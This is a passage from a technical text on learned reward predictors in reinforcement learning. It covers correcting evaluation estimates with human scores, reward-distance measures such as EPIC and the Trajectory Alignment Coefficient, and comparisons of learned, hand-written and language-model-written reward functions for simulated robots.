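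No single stopping point therefore suits every task, and predicted reward is not enough to find the right one because it may keep rising after actual quality peaks. Finding it requires an independent measure of quality, such as human scores that were not used to fit the predictor. Early stopping also has less direct support than the other defences. Bakshi and Bose present curves that show where a planner should have stopped, but they did not test a rule for finding that point during training.

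## Evaluating a policy with the reward predictor

A reward predictor can rate episodes that nobody has watched, so it can help evaluate a policy as well as train it. The simplest way is to run the policy many times, add up the predicted rewards in each episode and average the totals. Running more episodes reduces the random variation in this average but not the predictor's average error. A few human scores show how large this error is, and the program can then subtract it from the average.

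### Correcting the average prediction

The corrected estimate is

mean prediction over all episodes + mean of (human score − prediction) over the scored episodes

Suppose a walking robot runs 1,000 episodes with its final policy, and a person scores 50 of them, chosen at random, from 0 to 10. The mean prediction is 6.8 over all the episodes and 6.6 over the 50 scored ones, whose mean human score is 6.1. The predictor therefore overestimates the scored episodes by 0.5 on average, and the estimated mean human score for all 1,000 episodes is 6.8 + (6.1 − 6.6) = 6.3. This is higher than 6.1 because the 50 scored episodes seem to have been slightly worse than average.

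The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true average. For the corrected estimate it is about

√(σ_r²/n + σ_p²/N)

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the residuals (score minus prediction), σ_p is that of the predictions, n is the number of scored episodes and N the number of episodes with predictions. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the predictions 1.8, this gives √(0.64/50 + 3.24/1,000) = 0.13. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 2, their mean has a standard error of 2/√50 = 0.28.

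| Estimate | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 6.8 | 0.06, plus an unknown bias | not valid |
| Mean of the 50 scores | 6.1 | 0.28 | 5.55 to 6.65 |
| Corrected estimate | 6.3 | 0.13 | 6.05 to 6.55 |

A person would have to score about 250 episodes to get the same precision without the predictor. More unscored episodes would add little precision, since the standard error cannot fall below 0.8/√50 = 0.11 with 50 scores.

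In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this correction into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions. Their version averages the predictions over the unscored episodes only, which makes almost no difference here. They trace the formula to the difference estimator in survey statistics. The method's guarantee holds for any predictor, and better predictions give narrower intervals.

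The correction is also a form of control variate, a technique that reduces chance variation by using a second quantity whose average is known. Here the mean prediction over all 1,000 episodes is known, and the mean prediction for the 50 scored episodes is 0.2 below it, so the program adjusts the mean score to compensate.

### Inconsistent raters and poor predictions

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a control variate to combine human judgements of computer-written summaries and answers with automatic measures of their quality. They showed that it reduces the number of judgements needed by a factor of

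(1 + g) / (1 − ρ² + g)

Here ρ is the correlation between the automatic measure and the average judgement of many people, and g is the variance caused by raters' inconsistency divided by the variance of that average judgement. If inconsistency accounts for half the variation in scores, g is 1, and even a perfect predictor only halves the number of scores needed. In their experiments, g was often close to 1 and the automatic measures were weak, so the saving was only 7–13%. The fivefold saving in the robot example therefore requires a consistent rater as well as a good predictor.

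With a poor predictor, the full correction can be worse than using the scores alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = mean score + λ × (mean prediction on unscored episodes − mean prediction on scored episodes)

The best weight is the covariance of scores and predictions divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the predictions, where N now counts only the unscored episodes. In the robot example it is 0.97, so the program uses nearly the full correction. If scores and predictions had a correlation of only 0.3, the full correction would give a standard error of 0.32, larger than the 0.28 from scores alone. The best weight would then be about 0.32, which would give a standard error of 0.27.

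The weight λ also converts the predictor's units into those of the human scores. A predictor fitted to comparisons has no natural scale, so its returns might run from −40 to 90 while the person scores from 0 to 10. Subtracting one mean prediction from the other cancels any constant offset, and λ rescales the difference.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applies the same estimator to robot arms, with a simulated trial as the prediction and a real trial as the score. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, although in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The paper's intervals are valid for any number of trials and require knowing only the lowest and highest possible scores. The intervals in the table above instead rely on an approximation that can fail when rare events matter. For example,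 if one episode in 200 ends in a disastrous fall, a random sample of 50 episodes has a 78% chance of including no such fall.

### Which scores can correct the estimate

The scored episodes must be a random sample of the policy's episodes, unless the program selected them as informative and knows the probability of selecting each one. In a random sample of 50 out of 1,000, each scored episode represents 20. If the program instead selects half of all falls and one in 40 of the other episodes for scoring, it has to count the error on each scored fall twice and the error on each of the other scored episodes 40 times.

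The episodes must also come from the policy under evaluation. Scores collected over 10,000 episodes of training apply to many different policies, most of them worse than the final one, so the person has to keep some of the scoring budget for the final policy.

Finally, the program must not have fitted the predictor to the same scores. A neural network can memorize 50 scores. If it does, its predictions on those episodes match the person's scores and the correction is zero. In the example, the estimate would stay at 6.8 and look very precise.

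Setting some scores aside for the correction solves this, but leaves fewer for fitting the predictor. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) use every score for both purposes. With 50 scores, the program could fit ten predictors, each to 45 scores, and check each one on the five left out. They found that this method gives narrower and more stable intervals than setting part of the scores aside.

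### Why the predictor misjudges a policy it has trained

Training reinforces behaviour that the predictor overrates, so the predictor's errors tend to be larger on the trained policy than on earlier ones. Suppose the robot trains further on the same predictor and its mean prediction rises from 6.8 to 9.0. Subtracting the old error of 0.5 gives 8.5. But when a person scores 50 random episodes of the new policy, the average score is 6.0, while the mean prediction for those episodes is 9.1. The corrected estimate is 9.0 + (6.0 − 9.1) = 5.9, down from 6.8 − 0.5 = 6.3 before the extra training, so the robot has probably got worse.

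An old correction can be wrong even if the agent has not exploited the predictor. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robot policies with a model that judges whether an episode succeeded. In a test on new episodes, the model missed 8 of 276 successes and passed 24 of 224 failures. It would therefore report a success rate of 58% when the true rate was 55%. With the same two error rates, its bias depends on the policy:

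| True success rate | Rate the model would report |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28% |
| 55% | 58% |
| 90% | 88% |

If training favours failures that look like successes, the model will mark more than the original 11% of failures as successes, and the bias will grow. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that accuracy on existing records does not guarantee reliability once training has taken the policy into new states. For the final results, the researchers counted successes using the simulator's own signal or, on the real robot, fixed criteria.

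One of three common remedies is to check the reward predictor against held-out human scores from earlier episodes. This requires no new scoring if people have already scored those episodes, but it cannot detect errors on behaviour that the agent learned later.

A separate predictor, fitted to different scores and never used to train the policy, can expose errors specific to the first. If the first predictor's average rises during training and the second's falls, someone should watch the robot. But agreement between them proves little, because both may make the same errors. A second predictor that used the same camera could easily have missed the toy banana that Xu and Denil's robot arm dropped out of view. Dividing 50 scores between two predictors would also make both less accurate.

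Of the three, only fresh human scores for random episodes of the final policy measure the new errors directly. With these scores, the corrected estimate is valid even if it uses the predictor that trained the policy, because that predictor was fitted before the new episodes existed. If the policy has badly exploited the predictor, the residuals are larger, which widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. A separate predictor with smaller residuals can narrow the interval.

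Watching 50 eight-second episodes takes less than seven minutes. The person may still make the same mistakes as the predictor, particularly if the same person gave the training scores from the same camera angle. A second camera or a different rater makes the check stronger. If the program later adds the scores from this check to the predictor's training data, evaluating the next policy requires new scores.

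Using a check to choose between policies also makes it less independent as a measure of the one chosen. If ten equally good policies each have an estimate with a standard error of 0.13, the highest estimate will be about 0.2 too high on average. A person who wants to report the chosen policy's quality should score a new sample of its episodes.

### Held-out error and rank correlation

The estimates so far measure a policy. Designers would also like to know before training whether a predictor is good enough to train one.

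The usual check is held-out error, the average squared difference between scores and predictions on judgements not used for fitting. For comparisons, it is the share of held-out pairs that the predictor orders wrongly. Squared error includes differences that may not matter for training. For example, a predictor that is 0.5 too high on every episode has a squared error of 0.25 but ranks the episodes perfectly.

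Rank correlation removes such differences. Kendall's version takes every pair of episodes and calculates

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five episodes form ten pairs, so a predictor that orders nine of them as the person did has a correlation of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Most evidence on whether held-out accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality comes from language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but the relationship depended on which responses were in the test and weakened when the test prompts differed from those the policy later received. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark accuracy strongly predicted results when the reward model was used to select the highest-scoring of several generated responses. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether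 the policy and the reward model came from the same base model.

Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening predictor is a clear counterexample from robot control. It did very well on held-out human comparisons but failed when the robot searched hard for plans that the predictor scored highly. The held-out pairs came from the same recordings as the training pairs, so they did not include the robot's candidate plans.

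A designer could instead train a policy on the predictor and watch how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead, because the algorithm may fail to learn from a good reward, and a bad reward may produce the right behaviour by luck. For example, if a user prefers place A to B and B to C, an agent that has learned the order A, C, B still goes to A. The mistake appears only when something blocks the way to A and the agent goes to C instead of B.

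### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC, first removes any potential-based shaping, because such shaping changes the rewards but not the best policies. It replaces the reward of each step from s to s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. To see why this works, suppose someone has added the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential of a random state. The shaping then adds the following amounts to the four parts of the formula:

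| Part | Amount added by shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | −γ²m + γm |

These amounts add up to zero. The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor. It is 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1 for exact opposites.

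Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy that is best for one reward loses at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

under the other. The size is the root mean square of the reward, and K, which is at least 1, measures how well the sampled steps cover those that the two best policies take. With γ = 0.99, a reward of size 1 and the ideal K of 1, a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 16. A reward of 1 on every step would give a return of 100, so the bound is useful only for very small distances.

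They tested the measure on a simulated maze in which an agent has to get round a wall. A scripted scorer supplied the data for two reward predictors, one fitted to numerical rewards and one to comparisons. Two more predictors were trained with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The last reward, called Mirage, was written by hand to make the measure give a misleading result. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

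| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to numerical rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
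| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave −5.2. For the four learned rewards, a small distance correctly predicted a good policy, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Mirage trained one of the worst policies, yet it had the smallest distance under both random and expert movement because neither often reached the false goal. A mixture of the two revealed the problem because it got round the wall and then strayed. An over-optimised predictor resembles Mirage, and a designer usually does not know in advance where its false goals are.

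A large distance does not prove that a reward will train a bad policy, because two rewards may differ only in states that no good policy visits. This could explain how Konyushkova and colleagues trained good policies with inaccurate predictors.

EPIC's random draws also produce steps that could never happen, such as a robot moving across a room in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may give meaningless values for these steps, and proposes a distance that accounts for how the environment behaves. The greater obstacle for human feedback is that EPIC needs the true reward to compare with the predictor. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a substitute to a very large set of human judgements, which a benchmark's creators might be able to collect but someone with 50 scores does not have.

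### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward directly with a person's ranking of episodes. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y counts those that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a reversed order. If a person ranks one success above three failures of different quality, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure orders three pairs as the person does and ties the other three. Its coefficient is 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71.

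The coefficient also applies to policies ranked by their average return. In an example from the paper, a safe car trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than parking, although a sensible person would prefer to park. The two rankings disagree on this pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

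Every pair counts equally, so a high score can hide a dangerous error. Twelve episodes form 66 pairs, and a reward that gets only one wrong scores 0.97, even if that error lets reckless driving earn more reward than safe driving.

Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the episodes in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, so it can reverse the order of a pair's returns when the starting states differ.

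#### Studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, on the grid world with food and water that Booth and colleagues had used. In each round, a participant saw two rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 episodes, and had to choose the reward that fitted the expert's preferences. Each participant did four rounds in each of three conditions.

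| Information | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and ranking only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

This is good evidence that the coefficient can identify a very bad reward. In 11 of the 12 pairs in the study, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, while those trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52. The study is less informative about small differences. The expert's ranking also came from the number of steps without hunger, the same quantity that determined which policies were better, so there was no human error in it.

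Ranking 12 episodes was enough for a fair estimate in this small environment. Across 54 rewards, coefficients from 12 episodes had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 episodes raised this to 0.93. The researchers deliberately mixed poor, middling and good episodes. A sample of similar episodes could miss errors that occur in other kinds of episodes, as EPIC missed Mirage.

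*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study in which 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time the preferences came from a human, one of the researchers, who had compared pairs of video clips by eye. All participants saw the return that their weights gave to each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were small and the results within each varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

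Kharyal and colleagues found that R4's learned reward predictors generally had higher coefficients against the benchmark reward than those of rival methods, and that R4 also tended to train better policies. This agrees with the results for hand-written rewards, but the ratings came from a scripted scorer, not people.

The follow-up also turned the coefficient into a loss function for fitting a predictor to comparisons:

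loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted returns of the two clips, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference between the returns. One comparison can add at most 2 to the loss, so a mistaken answer has a limited effect, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit. In three simulated control tasks, predictors trained with this loss did at least as well as those trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. A designer who uses it needs a separate set of comparisons to evaluate the predictor, because training has already raised the coefficient on the training set.

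## Learned rewards compared with hand-written rewards in simulated control

In most tests of reward learning, a script computes the feedback from the benchmark reward, and researchers use the same reward to measure the trained agent's success. These tests show whether a program can recover a known formula from limited feedback, and how much feedback it needs. They cannot show that the agent behaves as a person would want, because no person gives the feedback.

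Suppose one Walker2D clip shows a steady walk and another shows a faster lurch with the torso bent double. A person may prefer the walk, but a scripted scorer rates the lurch higher because it covers more ground. A predictor fitted to the script's ratings will reward lurching and do well in the test, while one fitted to the person's choices may train a better gait but score lower.

Benchmark rewards are also simpler than many human judgements. In the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, every benchmark reward is a second-degree polynomial in the agent's inputs. They note that a simpler predictor than their neural network could have learned these rewards.

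An agent trained directly on the benchmark reward receives the same reward at every step that is used to score its final performance. An agent trained on a learned reward should therefore come close to that performance at best. If it does better, either the learned reward is easier to learn from or the two agents were trained under different conditions.

### Robots trained on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks: four robots that walk, run or hop, a swimming robot, an arm that reaches for a target, and two pendulums to balance. They removed the torque penalties from the benchmark rewards because a person watching a clip cannot see torques.

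| Feedback | Runs per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 700 scripted comparisons | 5 | Nearly as good as training on the benchmark reward, but less stable |
| 1,400 scripted comparisons | 5 | Slightly better than training on the benchmark reward |
| 700 human comparisons | 1 | Usually slightly worse than 700 scripted comparisons, but much better on the Ant task |

Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. Each task had only one human run, so chance could account for some of these differences. One of the researchers provided the human feedback for two of the eight tasks, and contractors who knew nothing about the method provided it for the other six.

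The human tests are not fully independent of the benchmark reward, because the contractors' instructions restated its aims in words. For the cheetah-like robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which it moved faster to the right. For the reaching arm, they were told that being near the target for a while and then far away is worse than staying at a middling distance. This gave them a way to add up rewards over a clip, which they might not have done by themselves. The results therefore show that people can apply a stated criterion to short clips, and that the program can learn from their answers.

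On the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to run, the contractors' instructions differed from the benchmark reward. Contractors had to prefer a robot that stood upright over one that did not, and to consider speed only if both clips were equal on posture. The benchmark reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but a robot can make up for losing it by moving fast. If the bonus is 1 per step, for instance, a robot sliding on its back at 2 metres per second earns more than one standing upright and moving at 0.5. The contractors' rule always favours the upright robot, so the predictor learned to rank posture above speed. This was in effect a better shaping reward than the benchmark's bonus, and the agent learned to run sooner.

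Learned rewards did less well in seven Atari games. With 3,300 scripted comparisons, agents matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but ended near that performance, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it. Agents trained on human comparisons often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven rates of labelling may explain why human comparisons were less effective.

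### Robots trained on scores and ratings

Liu and colleagues compared their method, which turns scores into pairs, with the SAC algorithm trained on the true reward. They used two running robots and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, and ran each task three times. A script converted each scored episode's return to a number from 0 to 10. In all four tasks, the agent with the learned reward started more slowly, because the predictor first had to learn what to reward, but it ended at the same level.

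The researchers also added random errors to the scores and rounded them to the nearest half point. When the errors had a variance of 0.4, the rank correlation between the noisy and the correct scores fell to about 0.8, and the agents did slightly worse. These noisy scores are more like a person's than exact scores are, but the errors average out to zero, which a person's biases may not.

For the button task, Liu and colleagues also plotted the progress of agents trained on human scores alongside that of SAC trained on the true reward. They report two users in one part of the paper and four in another, but either number is too small to show how much results vary between people.

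White and colleagues scored agents by the benchmark reward, but they compared agents trained on ratings only with agents trained on comparisons. They used scripted feedback and ten runs per setting. In a walking task with 1,000 judgements, agents trained on five or six grades did better than agents trained on comparisons. In a four-legged walking task with 2,000 judgements, agents trained on two or three grades did better than those trained on comparisons, and agents trained on more grades did worse. These results help a designer choose a form of feedback, but they don't show how much worse agents perform when trained without the benchmark reward.

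Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six tasks in which a perfect episode earns 1,000. A scripted scorer rated segments during training, and each method received the same number of judgements. The table gives the average return over the last 100 episodes of five runs. The last column shows the best of three methods that learn from comparisons.

| Task | R4 | Loss of White and colleagues | Best comparison method |
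|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah-like robot, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 was the best method or close to it throughout, but its agents earned only 45–75% of the maximum. Kharyal and colleagues plotted an agent trained on the benchmark reward in the same graphs, but their statistical tests compared R4 only with other learned rewards.

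Their study with human ratings allows an indirect comparison. The clips of the Reacher arm came from an agent trained on the benchmark reward for 1,000 episodes, and a random selection from the whole training run had an average return of −13.3. Agents trained on people's ratings of such clips ended with a worse average, −27.7. For the one-legged Hopper, the best clip earned 826 in at most 200 steps, a rate that would give about 4,100 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The agents trained on ratings ended at 1,410. These agents learned something useful from one hundred ratings, but far less than agents learn from the benchmark reward.

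### Why a learned reward can train faster

Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the benchmark reward, possibly because the predictor tends to reward the steps that lead up to high reward, as Christiano and colleagues suggest. Suppose a robot has to crouch before it jumps, and the benchmark gives 0 for the crouch and 6 for the jump. If the two nearly always occur in the same clip, a predictor that gives 3 to each fits the comparisons equally well. An agent that has learned only to crouch then earns 3 immediately, whereas under the benchmark reward it earns nothing until it happens to jump.

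This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. For agents trained on the predictor, Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied, because a changing reward requires more exploration. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread. Either change could speed up learning regardless of how the predictor divides credit. A clean test would be to train some agents on the benchmark reward and others on a finished predictor, with otherwise identical settings.

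The results of Liu and colleagues count against a general effect. Their agents learned more slowly than SAC with the true reward. Step by step within single episodes, the learned and true rewards rose and fell together after rescaling, with no clear shift of reward to earlier steps. Liu and colleagues scored whole episodes, which leaves the predictor more freedom to move credit than scoring 1.5-second clips does. A general effect should therefore have been easier to see in their experiment.

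In the cheetah task, Kharyal and colleagues found that a learned reward does not have to agree closely with the benchmark to train agents well. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the learned reward and the benchmark was 0.60 for R4 and 0.88 for PEBBLE, one of the comparison methods, but R4's agents earned 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. R4's reward may have been easier to learn from, as the explanation predicts. However, Kharyal and colleagues calculated the coefficients from training episodes, and better agents produce different episodes. R4's coefficient may therefore have been lower because its predictor had to rank a more difficult set.

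The evidence is better for shaping that people supply themselves. In the Ant task, the priority on standing upright came from the instructions, whereas in the driving game Enduro, contractors supplied the shaping by rewarding any progress towards overtaking another car. An agent that explores at random hardly ever overtakes, so the game's score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The agent trained on the contractors' judgements outperformed the standard algorithm trained on the score. Scripted comparisons did not help in the same way, which suggests that the gain came from what people know about the game.

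### Backflips and other new behaviours

People can also teach behaviour for which no benchmark reward exists. Christiano and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons that one researcher made in less than an hour. With 800 comparisons, a cheetah-like robot learned to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to stay level with other cars for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

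People can easily recognize a backflip, but a hand-written reward for one needs several terms. If a designer rewards backward rotation, the robot may roll on the ground. Adding a reward for height may produce jumps without a flip, and a bonus for landing upright also rewards a robot that never leaves the ground. The designer then has to weight the terms so that the complete movement scores higher than any part of it. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear how to write such a reward. They did not report trying one, so their experiment shows that human comparisons can teach a backflip, but not that a hand-written reward would fail or take longer.

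Six of the non-experts in the study by White and colleagues also taught this robot to do backflips, once with ratings and once with comparisons. The researchers watched videos of the best policy from each method and found that both could do a backflip, but the one from ratings was closer to what they had in mind. At the study's average speeds, the half hour for each method would give about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons. However, the researchers judged only the best policies and knew which method had produced each one.

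A benchmark's measure of success may also miss differences that matter to a person. Liu and colleagues wrote two scripts to score how a robot arm pressed a button. One gave higher scores for pushing with the tip of a vertical gripper, and the other for pushing with the side of a horizontal gripper. The program learned each style from the scores. A reward of 1 for a pressed button could not have distinguished the two styles, and a designer would have needed a separate formula for each.

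### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions. A designer describes the task and lists the quantities the simulator can measure, and the model returns a formula as code. Like a hand-written reward, the formula combines measured quantities, but a person no longer has to choose the terms and weights.

#### Eureka

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards and the program trains an agent on each. The program then gives GPT-4 the best reward to improve, along with the agent's success during training and the values of each term in the formula. If a term hardly changes during training, for example, the agent isn't learning from it. Without the values of the separate terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

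In one printed example of the revisions, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first version of the reward added the distance between the fingertips and the object, which rewarded the hand for staying away. Two students made the same mistake in the tests of HEPO. A revised version used exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 at contact and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1, and added a penalty for turning the object too fast.

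The rewards from this search did better than the experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks, and the average improvement was 52%. Ma and colleagues trained every agent with settings that other researchers had tuned for the experts' rewards, so the settings did not favour the language model. However, the comparison has a circularity similar to that of scripted scorers, because the program selected rewards by the same measure of success that decided the final comparison. This favours the language model, since an expert may also have cared about smooth movement or low energy use.

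Ma and colleagues studied this problem with a running humanoid. A person watched the robot and described in words what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then compared videos of this robot with videos of one trained on the best automatically selected reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human advice, although it ran a little more slowly and would have ranked lower on speed alone.

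#### RF-Agent

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, improved the search for good rewards. Eureka develops only the best reward of each round and discards the rest, so it can get stuck with a formula that started well but cannot improve much further. RF-Agent keeps all its attempts in a tree, in which each new reward branches off from the one it modifies. To choose the next reward to develop, the program calculates

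priority = score + λ × √(2 log(N + 1) / n)

The score is rescaled to between 0 and 1, n is the number of attempts in that branch, and N is the number in the branch above it. The program also adds the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is, which this example leaves out.

Suppose N is 20. Branch A has a score of 0.8 after ten attempts, and branch B has a score of 0.5 after two. With λ = 0.5, their priorities are 1.19 and 1.37, so the program tries B again. With λ = 0.1, the priorities are 0.88 and 0.67, so the program continues with A. The program lowers λ during the search, so it explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best rewards.

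Gao and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks. The table shows the results for seven of them with GPT-4o and 80 attempts per task. Each task has its own measure of success (Ant's is forward speed), but higher is always better. The last column rescales the results so that 0 is the result of training on the measure of success itself and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward.

| Task | Measure of success as reward | Expert's reward | RF-Agent's reward | Relative score |
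|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.14 | 6.75 | 7.10 | 1.05 |
| Anymal, a four-legged robot | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 3.01 | 5.89 | 6.37 | 1.17 |
| Quadcopter | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Allegro hand | 0.03 | 11.41 | 24.04 | 2.11 |
| Shadow hand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 14.09 | 1.65 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 10.7 |

Gao and colleagues report an average relative score of 2.68, but it falls to 1.34 without the cabinet task. The expert's reward hardly works on that task, so dividing by its small advantage produces a very large score. The language model's rewards are only slightly better than the experts' for walking and flying robots, and clearly better for robot hands. Experts have had more practice with rewards for walking, and a hand has many more ways to fail.

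The choice of language model also matters in the same calculation. Without the cabinet, Eureka's search averages 0.83 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 1.19 with GPT-4o. RF-Agent averages 1.25 and 1.34 with the same two models, respectively, so better search helps more with the weaker model. Both models are well behind current ones, so a designer today may need fewer attempts to get a good reward.

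The other ten tasks use two robot hands, for example to twist off a bottle cap or close a door. Gao and colleagues allowed 512 attempts per task, all with GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the experts on tasks where the experts' rewards already worked well, and did clearly better on most of the others. Eureka's search achieved less than half of the experts' success rate on three tasks, including stacking blocks.

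#### REvolve and human judges

Both Eureka's automatic search and RF-Agent need a program that measures success after each training run. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object that anyone who could write a good measure of success could probably also write a good reward. The objection is too strong for tasks like opening a cabinet, where success is easy to check but difficult to reach by trial and error. It applies much better to driving, where a designer would have to express good driving as a number.

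REvolve uses people's choices to rate rewards written by GPT-4. In each of seven rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards by changing a term in an earlier one or combining terms from two. The program trains an agent on each reward. People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of the agents, choose the better one, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. An Elo formula turns their choices into ratings, and GPT-4 receives the feedback when it writes the next rewards.

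For the final test, a new group of judges compared the best policy from each method. All ratings started at 1,500.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human judges | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve with an automatic measure | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
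| Eureka with an automatic measure | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert's reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

Under Elo ratings, judges prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). In each task, REvolve leads the expert's reward by about 180 points, or a 74% chance of winning a comparison. Using human feedback instead of an automatic measure adds 46 to 72 points, or a 57–60% chance of winning against the automatic version. This is some of the best evidence that human judgement improves on hand-written rewards, because different people provided the feedback and judged the results. However, Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds because each run was expensive.

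The experts' rewards in this comparison were not very strong baselines. The humanoid reward gives 15 on each step for staying upright and about 3.1 for each metre per second of forward speed. A robot would have to run at 4.8 metres per second to receive twice the reward of one that stands still, although the task was to run fast. For driving, Hazra and colleagues tried 17 sets of weights for the same four terms. The resulting policies scored between 0.26 and 0.65 on the automatic measure, so a poor choice of weights can reduce performance by more than half even when the terms are sensible.

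The automatic measure is also flawed, because it can understate differences that a person watching would see. In a test with heavier traffic, it gave a human driver 0.75 and a car trained on REvolve's reward 0.68, even though the human completed all 1,000 steps and the car lasted only 135 on average.

These studies show that language models can write better rewards than the experts' originals. None of them fitted a reward predictor to human judgements for comparison, so they don't show whether a reward written by a language model is better than one learned from the same human feedback.

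### Time, computation and correction

The methods make very different demands on people and computers. The table gives the requirements for one task.

| Method | What people supply | Agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor fitted to clip comparisons | 700 comparisons, 35 to 60 minutes | 1 |
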